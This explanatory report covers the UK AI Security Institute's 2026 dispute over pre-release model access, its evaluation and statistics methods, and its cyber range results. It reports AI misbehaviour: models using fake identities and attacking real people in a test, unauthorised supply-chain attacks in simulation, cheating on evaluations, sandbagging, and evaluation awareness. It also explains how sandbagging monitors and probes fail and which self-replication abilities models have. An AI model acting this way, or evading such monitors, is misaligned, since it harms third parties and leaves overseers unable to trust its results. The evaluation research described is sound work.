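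Other companies were still cooperating. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, the institute tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week, a model OpenAI rated "critical" for its cyber abilities. The Cabinet Office did not complain, and told reporters that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported that the decision had caused private concern in Whitehall and at the institute, according to people familiar with the matter cited by the Financial Times.

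Anthropic did not explain why it had left out the institute. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) pointed to the institute's July finding that an earlier model, Mythos 5, had used fake identities during a British cyber test. The article noted that Anthropic had not linked this finding to its decision, and there is no evidence that the company was punishing the institute. Anthropic's launch announcement said that the model was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. This wording suggests that Anthropic thought it needed the US government's consent before sharing the model with anyone overseas.

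### The September request

On 24 September, Politico first reported the White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic, which it attributed to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) identified Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official.

The official gave two reasons. The government wanted to be sure that American models were secure before companies shared them with partners. It also wanted to see them first "because they're American companies", which the official claimed had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). That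 complaint doesn't fit the institute well, since it belongs to a single national government, so the official's reasons are the better guide to what the White House wanted.

The claim of a consistent policy can't apply to the whole history of American testing, because the UK and US institutes tested Sonnet and o1 during the same period in 2024. It might apply to the months since June 2026. The UK institute's access to Astra in early September seems to contradict it, unless American testers had already finished with that model.

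Nobody has published the date of the request, so the order of events is uncertain. Kommersant and Butcher both wrote that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5.1 in response to the request. But Anthropic had launched the model without British testing more than three weeks before Politico's story. Either the White House made its request by the end of August, or Anthropic first acted on its own reading of American policy and the request came afterwards. Politico's account, as Stan relayed it, is that Anthropic "appears to have agreed so far", which fits either version.

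The scope of the request is also vague. In another article, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. By the time the story broke, the White House could no longer stop the institute from using any of these models that were on general sale. The institute stood to lose time with models before release and any access beyond an ordinary customer's.

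Anthropic confirmed in its announcement that access to Mythos 5.1 was limited to American organisations, and Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that his staff did not have the model. The evidence for the request itself comes from unnamed sources, but it is fairly solid because they include officials on both sides. A British official confirmed Politico's story to Bloomberg the next day. The evidence on how OpenAI responded is much weaker. Kommersant, citing Politico, reported that the companies did not object, while OpenAI declined to comment.

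### Whether the request covered Google

The reports of the September request name only OpenAI and Anthropic, but the official's reasoning would also apply to Google. Although Google DeepMind is based in London, its parent company is American, and it has a testing agreement with CAISI. The phrase "every new frontier model" would naturally include Gemini 4 Argon.

Google was most likely subject to the same general policy, whether or not the cyber director's office approached it in September. The evidence does not show that Google withheld a model. According to Butcher, the Telegraph's account of the reversal included Google DeepMind, but that could simply mean that American permission now covered all three big developers.

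### The October reversal and its terms

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had dropped its objection to companies sharing models with the institute before release. The administration gave no public reason for the change. Reuters, whose story ran in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), took the change as a sign of a softer line on international AI safety. It noted that two days earlier Trump's new AI task force had told developers they must report security incidents involving their models. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

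The British announcement the next day supports the Telegraph's story, because Narayan probably would not have said that the institute was testing the newest models if the White House still objected.

Neither government has published the terms of the reversal, and the press accounts mention no conditions, so it is unclear whether American tests must still come first. The White House had asked for this in September, but had not asked companies to shut out the institute permanently. Companies could share models with the institute "before release" and still have the Americans test first, as long as the American tests finished in time. Under the June order, a company might give CAISI a model 30 days before release and the institute the same model ten days before. British ministers could then truthfully say that access had returned, even though the Americans still went first.

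November's releases were an early chance to see how the new arrangement worked. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. It is unclear whether the institute had access to any of them before release or, if it did, which safeguards were on. Its researchers were still studying Anthropic's older work. On 23 October the institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a report on the July incident. The researchers could have run the report's experiments on Mythos 5 before or during the dispute, so it is not evidence of access to anything newer.

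### Who should test first

The case for American involvement is strongest for cyber attacks. If American agencies get early access to a model that is very good at finding software flaws, they can search their own networks and repair what they find before attackers have a similar tool. The US government can also run tests that Britain can't easily repeat, including classified ones with help from the NSA. But each additional tester increases the risk that the model, or a list of the flaws it has found, will leak.

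British testing had also caused trouble in July, when Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the institute's test. American officials could reasonably have wanted assurances about how the institute contained its tests before it received a stronger model, although they did not give the incident as a reason.

Keeping a model from the institute does little to keep it from attackers, since the institute does not release models to the public. Delaying its access makes American systems safer only if British testers are likely to leak what they receive, and no official has offered evidence that they are. Mythos 5.1 had already gone to a set of American organisations by the time the dispute became public, and it is hard to see why they posed less risk than a government body of one of America's closest allies. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told the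 Guardian that the AI companies lacked the security to stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, theft from the companies is the more urgent danger.

British ministers never published a detailed argument for early access, so their reasons have to be inferred from what the institute does. Much of the software that American agencies want to repair also runs in Britain, where hospitals and government departments need the same warning. A second tester can also catch what the first one misses, as the conflicting results on Sonnet and o1 suggest. If ministers relied entirely on CAISI's findings, they would see only what the Americans decided to share, and they would depend on an agency whose priorities can change quickly with the administration. Axios reported that one CAISI director was pushed out in 2026 after four days in the job.

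Duplicate testing takes up more of a developer's engineers' time shortly before a launch. That is a reason to coordinate the tests, but not to put one government ahead of the other. The 2024 exercises show that both can test at the same time without the Americans losing anything. If the US government is mainly worried about flaws in American systems, the institute could agree to report them to US agencies first and delay publication until the flaws are fixed. This would address the stated concern more precisely than withholding the model.

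The public evidence supports testing at the same time more strongly than making Britain wait. The harm to British testing from waiting would depend on how many days were left between the end of American tests and the model's release. The institute could still find a serious problem and get it fixed in two weeks, but its staff could do little more than start the tests if they had only one day.

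## How a test for dangerous abilities is built and scored

Testers who receive a new model a few days before its release have time to run evaluations but hardly any to design them, so they have to do most of the work beforehand. The institute chooses a harm, turns it into tasks and measures how well people do on them. Once it has the model, it tries to bring out the model's full ability, runs each task many times, scores the runs and uses the results to judge the real risk.

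The Frontier AI Trends Report is the fullest public account of the results and draws on UK AISI's research on more than 30 systems. The only edition so far, from December 2025, covers models released up to October 2025, so its scores are a rough minimum for the much stronger models of late 2026.

### From a harm to a set of tasks

One risk is that an AI model helps someone with no scientific training make a biological weapon. Testers can't stage the harm itself, so they identify what that person would have to do: understand the science, write a workable laboratory plan, and fix experiments that fail. Then they write tasks that require the same skills.

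The easiest tasks to run are questions, because a model can answer hundreds of them and software can mark the answers. The institute also sets "long form tasks", such as writing full laboratory instructions, and agent tasks, in which the model works with tools in a simulated environment. Uplift studies take more effort because they involve people. One group works with a model and another with only the internet, and the researchers compare how well each group does. These studies come closest to measuring what a model adds to a person's abilities, but it is hard to recruit volunteers and run laboratory sessions in the week before a launch.

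The institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the tasks, by accident or on purpose. But outside scientists can't check how closely the tasks resemble the real dangers they are meant to represent.

Many of the institute's evaluations run on Inspect, testing software that it wrote and made freely available in spring 2024. Inspect manages prompts, tool use and long exchanges with the model, and it can pass answers to a second model for marking. Testers can write a set of tasks once and run it on each new model under the same conditions. In June 2026 AISI added an Engineering Playbook, which sets out the methods the institute has developed while testing frontier models.

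### The human baseline

A model's test score means little without human scores to compare it with. UK AISI wrote two private question sets for biology and chemistry, each with more than 280 questions covering experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. It then gave the questions to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, so the questions were hard even for specialists.

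In 2022 the best models scored about 40% below the biology experts. Models overtook the experts in early 2024, and by 2025 they were up to 60% ahead. These percentages are relative to the experts' own score of 38%, so a model that is 60% ahead scores about 61%, a lead of 23 percentage points. That is a large lead, but a reader who sees only "60% ahead" could easily imagine a near-perfect score.

Comparing a model with experts is a good way to measure how much it knows. But to learn whether it makes an untrained person more dangerous, testers need to know what that person could do without it.

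### Bringing out the model's full ability

During elicitation, testers try different instructions and build a "scaffold", which is software around the model that lets it use tools or breaks a job into parts. On a public set of software engineering problems, the best scaffolds available in late 2024 raised the average success rate by almost 40% compared with a minimal one. Two weeks of concentrated work on a scaffold added nearly ten percentage points to one model's score on some of the institute's cyber tasks. The institute's researchers improved the scaffold on separate practice tasks, because tuning it to the test questions would inflate the model's score.

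Computing time can affect a model's score as much as its tools do. Testers measure it in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and cap it to keep tests affordable and comparable. AISI noted that until recently a higher cap rarely changed the score, because models lost track of long tasks or couldn't recover from mistakes.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, tested the same models with a range of token budgets. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. Models solved about 8% of the institute's cyber tasks only after using ten million tokens or more. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, one recent model had an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that would take a skilled person up to about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it achieved the same rate on tasks of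 up to about four hours.

In cyber security and software engineering, the researchers found that tasks that take a person twice as long need roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A model with a fixed number of tokens will therefore run out first on the longest, hardest tasks, which are often the ones that matter most for safety. If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, testers have found only a lower limit on the model's ability.

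More computing doesn't help on every task. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written. By that reasoning, they should help less with written advice about a laboratory experiment, because the model can't see whether the experiment worked.

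The institute now tests frontier models at several budgets and reports how the score changes between them. It is also trying to find the smallest budget that gives an informative result. Testers who use different budgets can reach different verdicts on the same model, so other testers need to adopt this practice too. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced a first guide to good practice from a network of ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union.

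### What ten runs can show

Models respond with some randomness, so the same model may fail a task once and solve it on the next attempt. UK AISI normally runs each task ten times per model. Suppose that a model succeeds in three of the ten runs. The obvious estimate of its success rate is 30%, but ten runs leave a lot of room for luck. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, shows how much:

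(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of runs that succeeded, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the numerator is 0.492 ± 0.343 and the denominator is 1.384. The interval therefore runs from about 11% to 60%, so the model may succeed at the task rarely or more than half the time.

Ten failures out of ten are less reassuring than they look. If the model's true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that the failures leave plausible, testers can set that chance at 5% and solve for p:

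p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all ten runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is 26%. A model with a higher true rate would fail all ten less than 5% of the time. The model could therefore still succeed about a quarter of the time, and at a rate of 26%, someone who tried another ten times would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

More runs narrow the range, but slowly:

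| Number of runs | 95% interval if 30% of runs succeed | Upper bound if no run succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% to 60% | 26% |
| 30 | 17% to 48% | 10% |
| 100 | 22% to 40% | 3% |

Testers would need about 300 runs without a success to rule out a success rate above 1%. A single run can use tens of millions of tokens, so this can be expensive. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps running tasks whose results are still uncertain and stops the others early.

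Both formulas assume that every run gave the model a fair chance to complete the task. If testers cut off all ten runs at the same low token limit, the model may have failed only because it ran out of tokens, and a hundred more runs at that limit would have the same problem. Testers therefore have to set a suitable token limit before they can trust the results.

The error bars in the Trends Report show how far the average success rate might move with a different selection of tasks. UK AISI calculated the success rate on each task, then divided the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of tasks. Readers can infer little from the error bars about any single task.

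Two models with the same average score can also differ in a way that matters for misuse. For example, two models would both average 30% on ten tasks if one always solved the same three tasks and never solved the rest, while the other solved each task in three runs out of ten. An attacker who kept retrying could complete all ten tasks with the second model, but only three with the first.

### From runs to a judgement about risk

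Some runs are easy to score because the model either finds a hidden piece of text or doesn't. Laboratory instructions have no single right answer, so the institute uses other AI models as judges to score them on a ten-point scale. A score below five means the instructions lack at least one essential component. Researchers checked the scale by trying selected instructions in a real laboratory. The judges can still be wrong, and the institute has developed a statistical method to assess how reliable they are.

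Testers also need to check what happened during a run. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how the institute's researchers reviewed 6,390 records of agents at work. They found runs that had failed only because the model refused the task or its tools broke. Cheating, by contrast, inflates scores, and in July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

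Even an accurate score measures only part of what it takes to cause harm. A person with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and has to avoid attracting attention. The danger of a given success rate also depends on how much time and material each failure wastes. Someone attacking a computer system may be able to retry hundreds of times in a day, so a 5% success rate could be alarming. A failed laboratory experiment can waste weeks and scarce materials, which makes the same rate much less useful.

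The institute also compares models with developers' own risk thresholds. A company can use this comparison to check whether its rules call for stronger safeguards, but the value of the check depends on how well the company chose its threshold.

### Biology and chemistry

In late 2024, UK AISI first saw models write feasible instructions for complex biological procedures, which goes well beyond answering questions about science. A model can produce detailed instructions in seconds, where a human expert would need several hours, and can tailor them to the reader's knowledge.

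The institute also tested whether frontier models help people without a scientific background write instructions for a virology procedure. One group used the models, and another used only the internet. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times higher with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The success rate implied by odds 4.7 times higher depends on how many people in the internet group succeeded. If 10% had succeeded, the rate with a model would be about 34%. If 30% had succeeded, it would be about 67%. Either would be a large effect, and even the low end of the interval is well above no effect. But the study measured writing, and a good plan doesn't give a beginner the manual skill to carry it out.

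Advice during an experiment may therefore matter more. On written questions about fixing failed experiments, experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. The best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts, and every frontier model the institute tested in 2025 beat them. In another test, the institute paired photographs with questions a beginner would ask, such as ones about contamination or an instrument reading. It ran each of three tasks 20 times per model. Experts scored between 42% and 64%, and models first outperformed them in mid-2025.

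In the institute's laboratory studies, beginners completed hard practical tasks when they had access to a model. Those who used it more were more likely to succeed, although this may partly be because more determined people asked more questions. The outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro, however, found that it gave little help to people without technical training. Both findings can be true if the tasks differed in difficulty or in how much practical skill they needed. The Trends Report does not give the number of participants or their success rates, so the laboratory evidence is weaker than the writing study's.

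Agents could search online databases for the genetic sequences needed in a design task, even when testers did not name the sequences. But they struggled to complete a whole design, for instance because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

AISI has since turned to specialised biological AI tools, publishing tests in October 2026 of whether coding agents could rebuild them from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to such tools offers less protection.

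### Persuasion

To measure persuasion, the institute's researchers asked people for their views on a political issue, had them discuss it with a model, and then asked again. They compared the change in views with the change in a control group. The study, published in Science on 4 December 2025, consisted of three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues.

Larger models were more persuasive. To separate the effect of size from other differences, the researchers gave open models of various sizes the same additional training. They also tested commercial models, whose developers use their own methods, and found the same pattern.

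Training a model specifically to persuade mattered more than its size, making it up to 51% more persuasive. Choosing a better prompt added up to 27%. With this training, small open models could rival much larger ones. People can therefore get a persuasive model without access to the most advanced ones, so testing the most advanced models before release can't remove the risk.

The most persuasive prompt told models to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but it also made their claims substantially less accurate. UK AISI lists model size as another factor that can raise persuasiveness while lowering accuracy, but the evidence for that is mixed. Among the open models trained identically, the larger ones were more accurate. Accuracy varied widely among the commercial models, which suggests that the developers' training methods mattered more than size.

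Participants talked politics with a model because researchers had asked them to, so the experiments show what a model can do once it has someone's attention. A second study looked at ordinary use by surveying nearly 2,500 UK voters. It found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used AI to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In the study's experiments, using AI increased belief in accurate information and reduced belief in false information about as much as people's own internet searches did. That is good evidence that an ordinary chatbot need not mislead voters, but it doesn't cover a model trained to win arguments.

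### Abilities relevant to loss of control

A model would need several abilities to escape human control, and the institute tests some of them separately. One is the ability to work alone for a long time. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed more than 40%.

Another is self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers. The institute's RepliBench evaluations break this into smaller tasks, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. Two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025.

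The models were better at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, than at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. In a real attempt, a model would also have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. UK AISI concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

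The danger a model poses depends on both its abilities and whether it behaves in ways that people did not intend. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. In these attacks, an attacker tampers with software or services that the target relies on. The simulations involved no real systems, but the finding is more worrying than a high RepliBench score because nobody had authorised the model to attack.

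### Limits of the tests and the institute's answers

A model that recognises a test may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI confirmed that models can do this subtly when told to. It then used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of unprompted sandbagging. It found no model reasoning about an intention to underperform, though in a few cases a model noticed the evaluation and acted differently. Clues that a model is being tested can be easy to find. In April 2026 AISI described an agent on its test platform that had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator.

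The institute is developing better ways to catch sandbagging. Some monitors check what a model writes, including its reasoning, while others, called probes, check its internal activity for signs of deception. Probes worked well on small models however hard the task was, while text monitors became less accurate as tasks got harder. Both methods lost accuracy when the institute tried a larger model on a complex task with tools, and they sometimes mistook honest errors for deliberate ones. Probes also need access to a model's internal workings, which the interface that developers usually give the institute doesn't provide, so the institute has to rely mainly on text monitors for closed models.

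Elicitation remains incomplete despite the larger computing budgets. UK AISI acknowledged that it often can't fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose) and doesn't always build a scaffold for each test. A criminal who stole a model could do both. The institute has published a protocol for elicitation experiments, but testers still can't do work that requires access a company hasn't granted.

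Short testing windows make all of this harder. The institute is working on ways to predict a model's performance at high budgets from runs with lower budgets, which would let testers learn more in a few days. But some risks arise before testing begins, because companies use new models internally while still developing them.

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argued that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". The technical priorities that the institute published on 12 October 2026 are the practices and controls it considers most urgent for dealing with this. The institute wants to develop them with companies and other partners, and hopes the results will later inform formal technical standards. The work follows the prime minister's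 commitment in September to principles for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency.

AISI added that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", so this work is voluntary for companies, as its testing is. Independent testers could be placed inside a company to examine its work during development. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends giving such testers access to internal systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. They would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every three months and have a clear way to raise urgent concerns. The heads of some frontier companies have already committed to hosting such assessments. Continuous access would ease the problem of short testing windows more than faster tests would, because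 testers could start before the company had set a release date.

Tasks also become too easy as models improve. Once every model beats the experts on a set of questions, a higher score is little evidence of added risk, and the test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. The institute plans to move on to harder scientific work, including forming hypotheses, designing experiments and predicting their outcomes, and to measure how much models help people with different levels of skill. It also has reason to keep some of the old tasks, because it found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set, even as their average scores rose.

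## The cyber tests and their results

The institute tests hacking ability with short challenges that each require a particular skill. It also builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which an agent must carry an attack through many stages. By April 2026, only one model had finished the institute's range for a small, weakly defended company. In tests reported that December, two OpenAI models got through a much better protected range on every completed run.

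### Short challenges

Many of the short challenges resemble "capture the flag" contests, in which hackers compete to recover a hidden piece of text from a flawed system. In a talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a researcher explained that the institute commissioned its own challenges before it began adapting public ones, because it expected to know better than a contest's organisers which risks it wanted to model. Software can mark both kinds. Contestants post solutions to the public challenges online, so they may be in a model's training data, but the contestants' times give the institute a human baseline at no cost.

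The institute grades its challenges by the experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes a set of 70:

| Level | Experience a person would need | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little knowledge of cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | Roughly 1 to 3 years | 25 |
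| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The tasks include finding and exploiting flaws in software, attacking websites, breaking cryptography and working out what an unfamiliar program does. For this comparison, each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Since the set has only eight expert tasks, reliably solving one more of them raises a model's score at that level by 12.5 percentage points.

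### What a range adds

The institute's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. In both, the agent starts with a foothold inside the network.

On a short challenge, the testers have already picked out the problem, while a range requires the agent to decide what to try next, remember what it has learned over many hours and recover from its mistakes. Small failure rates also compound over many steps. A model with a 95% chance of passing each of 32 independent steps would complete all of them only 19% of the time. Real agents can often retry a step, so their odds are better, but the calculation shows why a model can do very well on short challenges and rarely finish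 a range.

Results for two OpenAI models illustrate the difference. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, published its own results in September in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On separate challenges, the older GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% in simulated network attacks and 85% in finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in both. The gap was much larger on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every completed run.

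Ranges show less than challenges do about why a model fails. AISI noted that when a model stalls on a range, testers can't tell from its progress alone whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. AISI also has far fewer ranges than challenges, so it treats comparisons between models on ranges as weaker evidence.

### Results from April to July 2026

No model had finished The Last Ones until Claude Mythos Preview, made by Anthropic, did so in three of ten attempts, according to results the institute published in April. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon afterwards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average scores on the expert challenges of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts and never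 completed Cooling Tower. The top two models were too close to rank, because GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on the challenges and Mythos Preview was slightly ahead on The Last Ones.

In May the institute reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had also given to its partners. All the range results from that spring fit in a short table:

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
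| Mythos Preview, first version (April) | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May report | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

Each run on The Last Ones could use up to 100 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The rise from three successes in ten runs to six in ten is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because with so few runs the 95% intervals overlap widely (11% to 60% for three in ten, 31% to 83% for six in ten). Completing Cooling Tower is better evidence, because no model had done it before.

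AISI concluded from the newer version that a developer can improve a model substantially without renaming it. A test of one version may therefore go out of date while the model's name stays the same. The institute had also found that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and the spring's models exceeded this trend.

In July the institute and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. In May NIST had left the British institute out of its announcement of new testing agreements, so the joint assessment is evidence that the two bodies were still working together. But cooperation on a Chinese competitor's model doesn't show that Washington was equally willing to share access to American ones.

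The institute announced no cyber result for any version of Google's Gemini in 2026, although Narayan had said in October that it was testing Gemini 4 Argon. Readers therefore can't check Google's own scores, or its summaries of outside tests, against a British result. This gap has mattered more since October, when Google described Gemini 4 Carbon's cybersecurity abilities as state of the art.

### How the institute built Zero Energy

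By May the newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both of the institute's main ranges, which left little room to measure further progress. The institute responded with a series of harder ranges. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research.

The institute planted a weak route for the agent to find on its earlier ranges, but not on Zero Energy, where the agent had to find any way in for itself. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the institute built the range with SpecterOps, an American security company. The simulated network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for the most powerful accounts, and software on each machine that looks for signs of attack.

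Before any model attempted the test, the builders worked through how an attacker might approach the network, and specialists reviewed the security of its design. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on defending their systems, helped review the architecture. The work took five months in total.

The reviewers still missed an error in the network's configuration, which gave the agents more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended. The agents had no login credentials, but they began in roughly the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. Expert review is good evidence that the range followed sound principles, but it could not guarantee that the finished network matched the design.

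### How the models did

The institute gave each agent the single goal of gaining administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section, with no other guidance and no human help. It also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect performance in public use, where the safeguards are on.

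| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No success | No success |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability on this range, because a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret, because the institute said the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

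The headline figure came from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months that people had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. The comparison doesn't show how long skilled human attackers would need.

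The institute was also struck that both Astra models treated the network as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and making their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. The behaviour matters because an organisation can prepare for known techniques more easily than for ones an attacker devises during the attack. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that his staff had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

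The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI had released the model, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). So within about a month of the White House's reversal, the institute had access to at least one major American model before its release, with the cyber safeguards off. OpenAI then had only a few days to use the findings. It published its own safety report on the model on 17 November, and the institute published its findings on 1 December, after the launch.

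### Whether Zero Energy was a hardened target

OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability "Critical", its highest rating, if the model can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against "hardened targets", given only a broad goal. OpenAI rates both Astra models Critical and had given GPT-5.6 Sol the lower rating of High.

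The institute said that its results supported the Critical rating, particularly on the second condition. The three models' results also fit OpenAI's ratings neatly. How much support they give depends on whether Zero Energy was really hardened, and the institute's technical report, as Zorz summarises it, contains a long list of differences from a defended real network:

- No security team watched the network or responded to the attack. Automated protection was the only opposition.
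- The institute had turned off one set of Windows protections because it did not work well with the simulation software.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old equipment left over from earlier years.

Some of these differences made the attack easier, but others may have made it harder. A small network gives an agent less to search but also fewer ways in. Real employees make mistakes that an attacker can exploit, and forgotten equipment is often badly protected. This test can't show whether a typical company would be easier or harder to attack than Zero Energy.

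The missing security team is the most important difference. An agent that works for 15 hours on a real network has to stay unnoticed for much of that time, or work faster than the defenders can respond. Zero Energy did not test this, or whether a model could keep its access or do damage afterwards. Irregular's results suggest that evading detection could be a weakness. On its challenges for that skill, GPT-6 Astra averaged 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, even though it was better at finding flaws.

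Irregular also concluded in September that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". That seems to conflict with the institute's result for the same model, most likely because the two groups used "hardened" for different levels of protection. Differences in computing budget or in the testers' software could also have contributed. Zero Energy was much better protected than The Last Ones, but the institute couldn't quantify how much harder it was.

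For these reasons, the result is good evidence that a model can carry out a long, original attack alone, and weaker evidence that it could defeat a well-run organisation. The institute described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better software around the model, a larger budget or a human helper might improve them. That is true of performance on the range, but the models might do worse on a real network with people defending it.

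The institute kept internet access off throughout. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents with access to the open internet had acted against real people and organisations in a July cyber test. The institute plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. It also expects to test other developers' models on Zero Energy, which would allow the first direct comparison with Google's and Anthropic's models.

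### How far open-weight models trail

OpenAI can restrict who uses GPT-6.2 Astra, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. A developer gives up most of that control when it releases an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run it privately. Users can also alter the model so that it stops refusing the requests it was trained to refuse. The lag between closed and open models is therefore a rough guide to how long defenders have before an ability spreads beyond any company's control.

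In July the institute estimated this gap at four to seven months. It found the closed model that performed about as well as a newer open one, then counted the months between their releases. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On the short challenges, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier in February. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier in November 2025.

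GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on the range until step 11 of 32 and then stalled. This suggests that open models were catching up faster in individual skills than in sustained attacks, although the institute based the comparison on only a few ranges.

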